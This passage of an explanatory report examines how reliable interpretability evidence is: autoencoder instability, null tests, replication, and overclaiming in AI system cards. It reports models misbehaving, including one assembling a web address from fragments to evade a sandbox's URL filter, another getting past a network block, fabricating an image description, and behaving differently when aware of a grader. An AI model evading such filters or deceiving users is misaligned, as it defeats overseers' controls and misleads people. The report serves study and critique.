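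Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that performs the task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
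- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Because every input produces unique activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and select an activation that leads to the required answer. A perfect score may therefore reflect only the map's flexibility, not how the network works.

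The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small open-weight language models, sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They proposed an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even on untrained models with random weights.

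The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names missing from the training sentences. Linear maps gave more sensible results on the largest model tested, where their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively reassuring but cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

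A researcher can make such a claim more credible by using a simple map, testing it on new names, and running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. The misleading direction in GPT-2 small shows why the last check matters. It was linear and worked on new names, but the same search also succeeded in an MLP with random weights, which was a warning sign.

### Features, autoencoders and formal guarantees

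Features raise a similar problem, because different sparse autoencoders can divide the same activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a smaller autoencoder lacked about a third of a larger one's features. According to Lin and Liu, Leask and colleagues inserted features from the larger autoencoder into the smaller one to find out which captured information the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues also found that features from the larger autoencoder could be combinations of features from the smaller one.

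The missing third may mean only that the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. This would fit Anthropic's suspicion that its autoencoder for Mythos Preview was too small to have a feature for awareness of a grader. The finding about combinations is a bigger problem, because it suggests that a single feature in one autoencoder may correspond to several in another. A developer who attributes a behaviour to one feature might have named different features if they had trained an autoencoder of another size.

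Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove guarantees about how closely tools such as autoencoders match a model. Researchers usually measure an autoencoder's error on ordinary text, but Ladner and Althoff bound the worst possible error in a region around an activation. They let each number in the activation vary by up to a fixed amount and test whether the error could exceed a chosen limit δ anywhere in that region.

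Their main proposition is that the test is sound, meaning that if δ passes, no activation in the region has an error larger than δ. They also derive a lower bound on how many of the strongest features stay among the strongest throughout the region. A proof checker verified the steps they added to existing verification methods. The same approach works for transcoders, similar tools that approximate an MLP's output.

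The guarantees for existing tools were weak, especially in later layers. In an early layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved a typical worst-case error below 1, but small changes to the input could change the activations by about as much. Retraining an autoencoder to improve the guarantee reduced δ by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain. Some of this instability may come from the model itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

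In the paper's leading example, four biology features drop out of the eight strongest when the activation for a request about culturing a laboratory sample is altered slightly. An optimisation program found the altered activation within the range spanned by one-word paraphrases, so perhaps no real sentence produces it. The example is therefore better evidence that the tool is fragile than that an ordinary rewording would fool a safety monitor.

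Despite the title, Ladner and Althoff do not prove that mechanistic interpretability must fail. Their results also do not solve the identification problem, because two autoencoders with different features could both have a small δ. An autoencoder with a good guarantee could also lack the feature that matters, such as one for deception. Each guarantee covers one layer and a limited range of inputs, and Ladner and Althoff have not yet managed to combine them into a guarantee for a whole language model.

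### What interpretability papers disclose

Lin and Liu audited whether papers state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims. They selected ten papers by hand, and one person coded them using evidence from the main text. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so, and three more partly did this.

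In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little evidence, because they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper had one. They also often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a score instead. Either 19 or 26 of the papers relied on a score in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

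Lin and Liu offer the ten papers as support for a norm that authors should state and test their assumptions, not as an estimate of how common the problem is. One of their main examples is the circuit in GPT-2 small. They point out that Wang and colleagues did not state the assumption that patching leaves unused pathways inactive, and that Makelov and colleagues later showed how it can fail. However, that failure involved patches along single directions, while Wang and colleagues mainly intervened on whole components. If they had stated the assumption, readers could have seen more easily which claims the later result affected.

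### When an explanation need not be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider a practical reply to these problems, which is that an explanation can help predict and control behaviour even if other explanations fit equally well. They note that Wu and colleagues defended their search method partly in this way.

Researchers can edit an MLP's weights so that a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues argue that such edits can work through the same kind of dormant pathway as their misleading patch, even if that MLP doesn't store the original fact. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to answer "Rome". But if a release document claims that the developer found and removed the stored fact, the edit's success is poor evidence for that claim.

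The practical reply is enough for effect claims. If changing an activation reliably changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, that remains true even if other changes would do the same. The reply is also enough for presence claims, because a sound probe shows that the information is there even if other probes can read it elsewhere. A well-measured difference claim also holds, as long as it doesn't attribute the difference to a particular mechanism.

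Whether a claim about a circuit can be true of several circuits at once depends on its wording. Several circuits that work differently can each fit the claim "these heads reproduce 87% of the model's performance", but at most one of them can fit "this is how the model completes the sentence". Showing that an internal state predicts and controls a model's behaviour is not enough to show that the state is a particular belief. In tests, a state that registers artificial wording could predict and control behaviour just as well as a belief that the model is being tested. The two could differ in a realistic test, where the model might believe it was being tested without any artificial wording to set off the other state.

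A claim that a model has no mechanism of a given type is true only if every possible mechanism of that type has been ruled out. A developer who finds and disables one cause of deceptive behaviour could leave another in place. GPT-2 small shows how this can happen in a simpler task, where backup heads partly take over when the main heads are disabled.

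## Whether findings repeat when others redo the work

Researchers who argue about which mechanism explains a result assume that the result is sound. Others can test this assumption by redoing the work. In a reproduction, they run the original code on the original data and should get the same numbers. In a replication, they collect new data or train a new network and check whether they get the same finding. In a robustness test, they change the method. Not everyone uses these terms the same way.

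Running Wang and colleagues' code on their original sentences would be a reproduction of their finding about the circuit in GPT-2 small. Testing the circuit on new sentences, or looking for a similar circuit in a copy of GPT-2 trained from scratch, would be a replication. Replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with zeros instead of averages would test robustness.

How a finding needs to be replicated depends on what it claims. A release document usually describes one model, so its findings don't need to hold in a different model, but they do need to hold when someone retrains the tool used to study that model. Otherwise, they may reflect the tool rather than the model.

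### What happened when psychologists redid 100 studies

The best-known attempt to measure how often findings repeat comes from psychology. In August 2015, a group of 270 scientists called the Open Science Collaboration published the results of redoing 100 recent experiments from three leading journals. According to Fabry and Fischer (2015), in *Replication*, qualified teams used the original materials and consulted the original researchers while preparing. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals.

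The meaning of the 36% figure is disputed. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* puts the replication rate between 36% and 68%, depending on how success is defined. The highest figure comes from pooling the original and repeat data, which is generous if journals mostly published studies with positive results.

A rate of 36% could arise if nearly all the original effects were real but exaggerated, or if some were accurate and many were false. The repeats had an average power of 0.92, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If all 97 significant effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have appeared again. But a study with that power has only about a 39% chance of detecting an effect half as large.

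Other projects found quite different rates. *Should We Strive to Make Science Bias-Free?* lists replication rates of 30% and 77% in psychology, from projects that redid 10 and 13 studies respectively. It also lists a company's attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, of which only six held up. Interpretability doesn't yet have a comparable survey, and psychology's rates can't be used as an estimate for it. Three of the causes of failed replications do apply to interpretability, however.

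Flexible analysis is one reason a finding can fail to repeat. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* describes how a paper reporting evidence that people can sense future events led many psychologists to worry about how much freedom researchers have in designing and analysing a study. Interpretability researchers also have plenty of freedom, since they choose the layer, the prompts, the measure and the steering strength. Someone who tries 20 unrelated analyses, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Anthropic tried four steering vectors on Opus 4.6 and reported all four, though only one had much effect, so readers could take the number of attempts into account.

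Selective reporting hides failed attempts. The original psychology studies had a 97% success rate, which is hard to believe unless many unsuccessful studies went unpublished. Lan and colleagues point to a similar incentive in interpretability, where checking or correcting small parts of other people's papers brings much less prestige than publishing something new.

Missing materials are the third cause, and sharing data only partly solves the problem. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* describes an attempt to recompute the results of 25 psychology articles whose data were public. The researchers succeeded for nine articles without help and for six more with help from the original authors. The main obstacle was unclear descriptions of the analysis. Of the 789 values checked, 37 were still off by more than 10%, but no article's conclusions appeared to be affected.

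Interpretability has a big advantage over psychology in replicating findings, because anyone can download exactly the same copy of GPT-2, while psychologists need new volunteers, who may differ from the old ones.

### Two explanations of the same small networks

Even under nearly ideal conditions, two teams can redo the same work and disagree about what they found. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on problems such as combining permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and doing one after another always gives a permutation from the same set. The network receives two permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to name the combined permutation *ab*. It has one hidden layer, and researchers can check its answers for all 14,400 possible pairs.

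Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation *a* a matrix ρ(*a*), which is a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*) gives ρ(*ab*). On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and compares the product with every candidate answer *c* by summing the diagonal of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*. This sum is largest when *c* is the right answer.

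They measured how much of the variation inside the networks such matrices account for. In one network trained on permutations of five objects, the matrices accounted for over 99.9% of the variation in the input and output weights and about 90% in the hidden layer. The product ρ(*ab*), the crucial intermediate step, accounted for only about 12%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps determine one fact about the answer, such as whether *ab* moves object 1 to place 5. This happens when *b* moves object 1 to some place and *a* moves whatever is there to place 5. The neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on where *b* puts object 1 and one that depends on the place from which *a* fills place 5. The numbers cancel if the two places are the same. If the sum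 is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5. Other neurons, with the signs reversed, cover the cases where the sum is negative. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any permutation.

The permutations that move object 1 to the same place form a coset. If Stander and colleagues are right, a neuron should receive the same number for every permutation in a coset. They divided the variation within cosets by the total variation, and for most neurons in 228 networks the ratio was less than one in a million. Luck can't produce ratios that small, even though they searched every possible family of cosets for the best fit, which can make a weak pattern look real.

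They also swapped the weights for *a* and *b*, which reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced it to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as their account predicts. They found that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account equally well, and they could not find the multiplication itself, except in the trivial case of whether a permutation is odd or even. The disagreement was friendly, and they thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

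Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks and found that both patterns were real and had a common source. Multiplying by ρ(*a*) rearranges five evenly spaced arrows among the same five positions. The arrows need four dimensions, but three arrows pointing to the corners of a triangle are a simpler example. The number a neuron receives is how far one of the moved arrows points along a fixed direction. This number comes from the matrix ρ(*a*), as Chughtai and colleagues thought, and it is the same for every permutation that moves the arrow to the same place, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues saw.

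Both earlier accounts were therefore right about single neurons, but neither fully explained how the neurons combine to give the answer. The new account also explains why networks in the original data learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common type needs only five arrows, and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy in less time than trying every question. The networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. The programs based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Those based on their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. A guarantee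 of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the result also depends on how well the informal idea was translated into a program. A different test is a bigger problem for Stander and colleagues. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network that could not have worked by the coset method, and the results went in the same direction.

Lan and colleagues use this dispute as their main example of why interpretability needs auditing and attribute it to inconsistent methods. But all three teams studied the same task with the same kind of network, and many of their measurements agreed. The difficulty was that several mechanisms can fit the same data, and progress came from a test that an incomplete explanation was unlikely to pass. Researchers still use the setup, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) extends it to three related tasks.

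### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

A "seed" determines the random numbers from which an SAE's training starts. If SAEs find the features a model uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired features from one SAE with features from the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

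Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had sensible meanings, such as abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases.

These figures depend on the type and size of the SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of an older type, found that more than 90% of features were shared, and Paulo and Belrose confirm that the older type is more stable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, though most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever.

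Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features matter less. Removing them damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words, and as a group they covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE. This suggests each SAE divides up a real region in its own way, so the instability is not just noise.

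This is reassuring about SAEs as a whole, but less so about a single feature in a system card. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a feature for something like hiding evidence might well be rare. The developer can check whether such a feature is stable by retraining the SAE a few times.

Stability is also different from accuracy. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, a type of SAE called TopK recovered 43% of the true features under realistic conditions, while the other three types recovered at most 9%. Yet Paulo and Belrose found TopK to be more dependent on the seed.

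### Running the tools on untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a tool appears to find a learned mechanism in it, the result is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues applied this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to maps that highlight the parts of an image most important to a model's output. They randomised the weights of image models and found that some of the maps still looked plausible.

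Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature in words, then used the description to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature. Scores on this task were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They were close to chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

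The features themselves did differ between trained and untrained models. In an untrained model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such features are easy to describe because even random weights turn the same word into similar activations each time. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned computations, but they stress that SAEs may still find them. The paper's earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, put less emphasis on the scores as the problem.

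Korznikov and colleagues reached a similar result in 2026 by randomising the SAE and leaving the model unchanged. They held some of the SAE's parts at or near their random starting values while the rest learned. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 for making targeted edits, compared with 0.72. But one version required each feature's direction to keep a cosine similarity of only at least 0.8 with its random start. That leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6, so good scores for that version don't show that learning is unnecessary.

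*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a language model with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

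As a remedy, they propose a null test, which runs the same analysis on a system that lacks the supposed mechanism. A researcher could compare a probe's score on the trained model with its scores on 20 randomised copies. The chance of the trained model beating all 20 by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Other null tests randomise only one block of the model or shuffle the labels on the examples. Several of these take no more compute than running the model once, so compute is a poor reason to skip them. Anthropic's steering vectors about trains were a similar control.

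Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers who judge a tool by its usefulness should still compare their results with a null, because a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest ideas. They consider beating a random network a minimal test, since a probe that passes may still detect something the model never uses.

### Who is redoing the work

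Most of these checks began as separate projects by interested researchers. Second Look Research is trying to make replication more regular. In summer 2026 it ran a fellowship for redoing AI safety studies, including some on newer models. For example, the results of Google's experiments on monitoring written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the original study. The group also tracks whether models can use meaningless filler words to do extra reasoning that nobody can read.

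The group's experience with replication resembles psychology's. Published code was sometimes incomplete or had different settings from the paper. Once the group has a working version, trying a new model can take a single command, and the group expects most reruns to cost no more than $5,000. It planned to have a part-time undergraduate run selected experiments whenever an important model appears. A new model may have been trained on the original paper and recognise the scenario, a problem that most psychology experiments don't have.

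Lan and colleagues propose a broader system, called continuous reviewing, in which people would post replications, failed attempts and partial results on a shared platform and get credit for them. Peer review normally ends when a paper appears, and later criticism is scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where newcomers rarely find it. On the platform, each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims. Researchers would also use the platform to debate guidelines, such as when to require a null test.

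Such a platform might have helped with the group-operation networks by putting the conflicting papers and the later reconciliation in one place, but it would not have produced the reconciliation, which took a new idea. Lan and colleagues worry that a checklist could give a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. The biggest practical problem is that the platform needs active users and, as they acknowledge, does not have any yet, whereas psychology's large project had 270 scientists who had agreed to do the work.

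Neither effort can do much to check findings about the internals of closed models. Second Look Research can test GPT-5.5 because those experiments need only the model's text output. The interpretability studies in this section used networks small enough to train from scratch, or models with public weights such as GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama. Outsiders can't try to reproduce the finding about the invented test result because they have no access to Claude's internals.

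Anthropic can repeat its own work, as it did when it suppressed signs of a test in a second model, but the same team is likely to make the same analysis choices again. Outsiders can test the methods on open models, for instance by checking how often a publicly released NLA describes something false. That error rate would help readers decide how far to trust NLAs in general, but it might not apply to Claude, and it could not confirm what Claude represented in that coding session.

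## How release documents can claim more than the evidence shows

Outsiders can't redo the work on Claude's internals, so they depend on how Anthropic words its findings. Overclaiming means stating a finding more strongly or broadly than its evidence supports. Researchers can overclaim even when their data are accurate and they ran every experiment properly.

In documents about a model's internals, an overclaim usually crosses at least one of five gaps:

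1. from an early snapshot to the released model
2. from the presence of information to its effect on behaviour
3. from a numerical pattern to a word such as "aware" or "guilt"
4. from selected examples to typical behaviour
5. from "we found nothing" to "nothing is there"

### The five gaps in Anthropic's cards

The first gap appears in the key findings of the June 2026 card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 occasionally reasons about being graded, and that this reasoning affects some of its behaviour, such as how much it stresses that it is following instructions. The experiments behind the second claim used another version of the model. About seventy pages later, Anthropic warns that this version differs from the final one in ways that could lead to significantly different results. The September card is more careful, because the caption of its figure on the invented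 test result specifies "an early snapshot" of the model.

The June card's discussion of a search that ended early crosses the second gap, from presence to cause. Mythos 5 was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it made one search, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped with 2.43 million tokens left in its budget. The NLA readouts included "token budget exhaustion", and Anthropic suggests that the model stopped partly because of a mistaken sense that it was running out. The readouts support, at most, the claim that this sense was present. Researchers could have tested whether it affected the model's behavior by suppressing the supposed representation and running the search again, but the card reports no such test for this case. In another case, the model stopped writing harmful text while the readouts described a test of its compliance, and Anthropic says it can't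 determine whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

The third gap is easiest to see in the April card on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that when the model emptied files it could not delete, it internally represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. The evidence is the feature labelled as guilt, but the texts that activate it most strongly may have other things in common besides guilt.

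The same card attributes some of the model's refusals to a "guilt/refusal circuit", but does not name the circuit's components or test its faithfulness. Part of the evidence is that the ten emotion vectors most similar to an "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Their cosine similarity to the feature was only about 0.13. The similarity between unrelated directions in a large model is usually even closer to 0, so the link may be real, but it is weak evidence for calling the circuit "guilt". Anthropic does present the explanation as a belief, not an established result.

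The fourth gap arises because the June card's examples come from transcripts that Anthropic had already flagged as concerning or misaligned. Anthropic also monitored most of its internal traffic and found Mythos 5 circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, though this figure includes only what an automated system detected. A reader who saw only the examples could easily think such conduct was common.

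Anthropic mostly avoids the fifth gap by reporting what it observed. It reports no "egregious increases" in misaligned tendencies after suppressing the model's awareness of a grader. However, its coding experiments quantified only three presentation habits, and it says it has no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit rules in general. Shortening the finding to "grader awareness is harmless" would therefore overstate it.

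### The evidence behind "is aware"

The June card's most prominent statement about internals is in the summary on page 4, where Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Page 99 limits this claim to "some cases along these lines". On page 162, Anthropic cautions that NLAs can hallucinate and says it does not treat their output as a reliable record of the model's thoughts. It adds that the readouts alone indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, but do not establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

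One of the two examples of unspoken awareness of misconduct is quite convincing. The model had been told not to access the internet directly, and the sandbox had rejected its first request and flagged the web address. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would next check whether the network was reachable. Its next command built the address from fragments, starting with "ht" and "tps://", which hid it from the filter. The readouts at those fragments included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

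There is hardly any other reason to split an address this way, so the command itself is good evidence that information about the filter shaped the action. The readout is consistent with this but adds little, because the describing model could have identified the trick from the fragments. In a separate episode, the model used another technique to get past a network block. It wrote that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls" in its reasoning, which can be read without access to activations.

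In the other example, someone asked the model about an image that had been replaced with a placeholder. The model described the image in detail, and references to fabrication appeared repeatedly in the readouts. This is dishonest, but it is not reckless or destructive as the summary uses those words. None of the eight episodes in this part of the card shows the model destroying anything. Anthropic ran the analysis on many more transcripts, so it may have unpublished cases that fit the summary better.

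The April card reports that in the session where Mythos Preview searched a program's memory for login credentials, Anthropic found only signs that the model registered its actions as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, and no clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong. Anthropic also warns that readouts "may confabulate details". A concept that recurs in the readouts can still support the claim that the concept is present, but the June summary claims more than that.

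The June summary therefore overclaims mainly in scope. "Indicate" is a fair hedge, but "these actions" refers to all of the reckless and destructive conduct, and the evidence concerns only some of it. A more accurate version, one word longer than the original clause, would be "In some flagged transcripts, text readouts described an action as breaking a rule while the model was taking it."

By September, the analysis of internals no longer included the caution about hallucination, although Anthropic still cites the paper that discusses the problem. The language was no weaker than before. One of the ten patterns, for example, is that the model invents something and "internally knows it was fabricated".

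### Whether to use psychological words

Anthropic defends using psychological terms in the September card's model welfare chapter. It argues that these terms describe much of Claude's behaviour well, and that recent models have internal states that resemble negative emotions and influence what they do, including misaligned actions. It makes no strong claim about whether the model experiences anything.

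A defender can add that people already use "aware" in a functional sense. A pilot is aware of a warning light if the information reaches the pilot and can guide what they do next. In that sense, the model that split the web address was aware of the filter. Describing only activations and vectors would be safer, but many readers would not understand that the model had got round a rule on purpose. If a card is meant to warn people, a familiar, roughly accurate word may do more good than an exact phrase that only specialists can follow.

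The main objection is that familiar words lead readers to expect things that haven't been tested. If a colleague knows that an action is against the rules, we expect them to admit it when asked, to recognise the same rule in other wording, and to be able to stop. A readout from a single transcript doesn't establish any of this about a model. "Guilt" suggests even more, including regret and a wish to make amends. Steering with the "unsafe and risky code" feature also showed that the effect of such a state can reverse as its strength changes, which few readers would expect of an emotion.

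The tools make this problem worse because they produce human language. An NLA learned to write from human text, and during one long coding session its readouts included "I'm tired, risk of errors increases". Anthropic puts "fatigue" in quotation marks in the heading for this episode but omits them in the key findings, where it writes that the model attributes stopping early to fatigue. The activations might represent a long session, diminishing returns or a growing number of mistakes, and the NLA could describe any of these as tiredness.

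Neither side's argument justifies banning these words. "Aware" is acceptable if a card defines it to mean that information is available to the model and affects its choices, and if an experiment supports both parts. If the only evidence is a readout, "the readout described" is better. "Guilt" is harder to defend because a developer would need evidence for several further properties and could usually write "a feature associated with wrongdoing" instead.

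### Caveats, causal checks and corrections

The June card's work on grader awareness shows how a developer can narrow the gap between showing that a representation is present and showing that it causes behavior. Researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each coding transcript and had another model judge whether the NLA readouts mentioned a grader. They checked the results against simple vectors built from contrasting prompts, such as one about writing code and one about writing code for a grade. Transcripts that the NLA marked as grader-aware also scored higher on these vectors. Anthropic also reports that sparse autoencoders did not reveal the same awareness.

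The researchers then steered the model away from grader awareness. It became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward on these tasks also fell. They also rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, which reduced the same habits but lowered grader awareness only modestly. The company concludes that grader awareness is one of several causes. Without the experiment on rewritten prompts, it could have correctly identified grader awareness as a cause but overstated its importance.

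Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Claude judged the section fair and noted that it limited its claims about what testing had not found to the methods used. Anthropic considered the review's tone slightly warmer than Claude's own list of concerns justified. Claude also mistakenly wrote as if it were the model under assessment. The request did not cover the summary, which repeats the alignment section's claim about awareness without the words "in some cases".

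Developers can correct a card after publication, and Anthropic lists its corrections at the front. Anthropic corrected a statement about training data in the November 2025 card on Opus 4.5. In the February card on Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered several scores after a better detector found more cheating. These are some of the more important corrections:

| Card | Date of correction | Original version | Corrected version |
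|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | The company trained only on the public training set of a puzzle benchmark | It trained on the public test set too, though it tested on other puzzles |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 83.97% on a web search benchmark | 83.73% |
| Mythos Preview | 8 April 2026 | A quotation from Mythos Preview | Removed, because it came from Opus 4.6 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 25 June 2026 | Alignment risk "low" in the summary | "Very low", as in the body |

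The misattributed quotation resembles the first gap because it presented evidence from one model as evidence about another. Anthropic removed it a day after publication. The June error overstated risk, because the summary rated Fable 5's risk "low" for 16 days when Anthropic's assessment was "very low". Anthropic used the "very low" rating as a reference point when it assessed Opus 5 in July. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

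None of the corrections listed in the February, April and June cards changes a finding about internals, but this is weak evidence that the findings are right. They may contain fewer errors, but a mistaken readout also leaves no obvious sign, whereas people can recheck a benchmark score against a known set of questions and answers.

### How an overclaim causes harm

Suppose a customer reads in a release document that a model is aware when it breaks rules, and that the developer can detect this awareness. The customer may infer that the developer would have noticed any serious misconduct, and so let a coding agent delete files without confirmation. The document did not say that the developer would have noticed, and the developer may have examined only transcripts it had already flagged. If the agent then deletes the wrong files, the customer will have given up a safeguard because of an inference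 that the wording encouraged.

A developer that makes the same mistake internally can weaken its behavioural tests. Suppose again that an audit misses a problem 30% of the time and an independent internal search misses it 50% of the time, but managers believe the search misses it only 10% of the time. They cut the audit to save money, and its miss rate rises to 60%. They expect both to miss the problem 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1), but the true figure is 30% (0.6 × 0.5). The full audit alone would have had the same miss rate, so the exaggerated claim about the internal search has cancelled its benefit.

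An overclaim can also earn a developer a reputation for safety that it doesn't deserve. Reporting that "the model is aware that it is breaking rules" makes the company's tools look better, even though it makes the model look worse. A rival that ran more causal tests and reported "weak evidence" might seem less capable to a customer, an investor or a job applicant. If readers can't tell which claim was better tested, companies have less reason to pay for the tests. This doesn't mean Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, since it has published many unflattering findings it could have kept private.

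### Experiments on explanations and trust

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two common kinds of tool for explaining models' predictions. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Since the participants were professionals, expertise alone may not keep readers of a system card from making similar mistakes.

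A larger set of experiments tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's inputs and weights, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. People who saw a simple model's weights were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

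Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested human-AI teams on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the people. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and the teams did no better with explanations than with the advice alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

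Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer sufficiently easier to check. For example, people can check a highlighted path through a hard maze by following it.

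A readout of a closed model's activations gives an outside reader nothing comparable to check. It looks like an explanation, often a vivid one, so these studies suggest it could increase trust without improving judgement. But none of them tested system cards. Readers of a card judge a developer's claims over a longer time rather than deciding whether to accept a single answer, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

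### Warnings that readers miss

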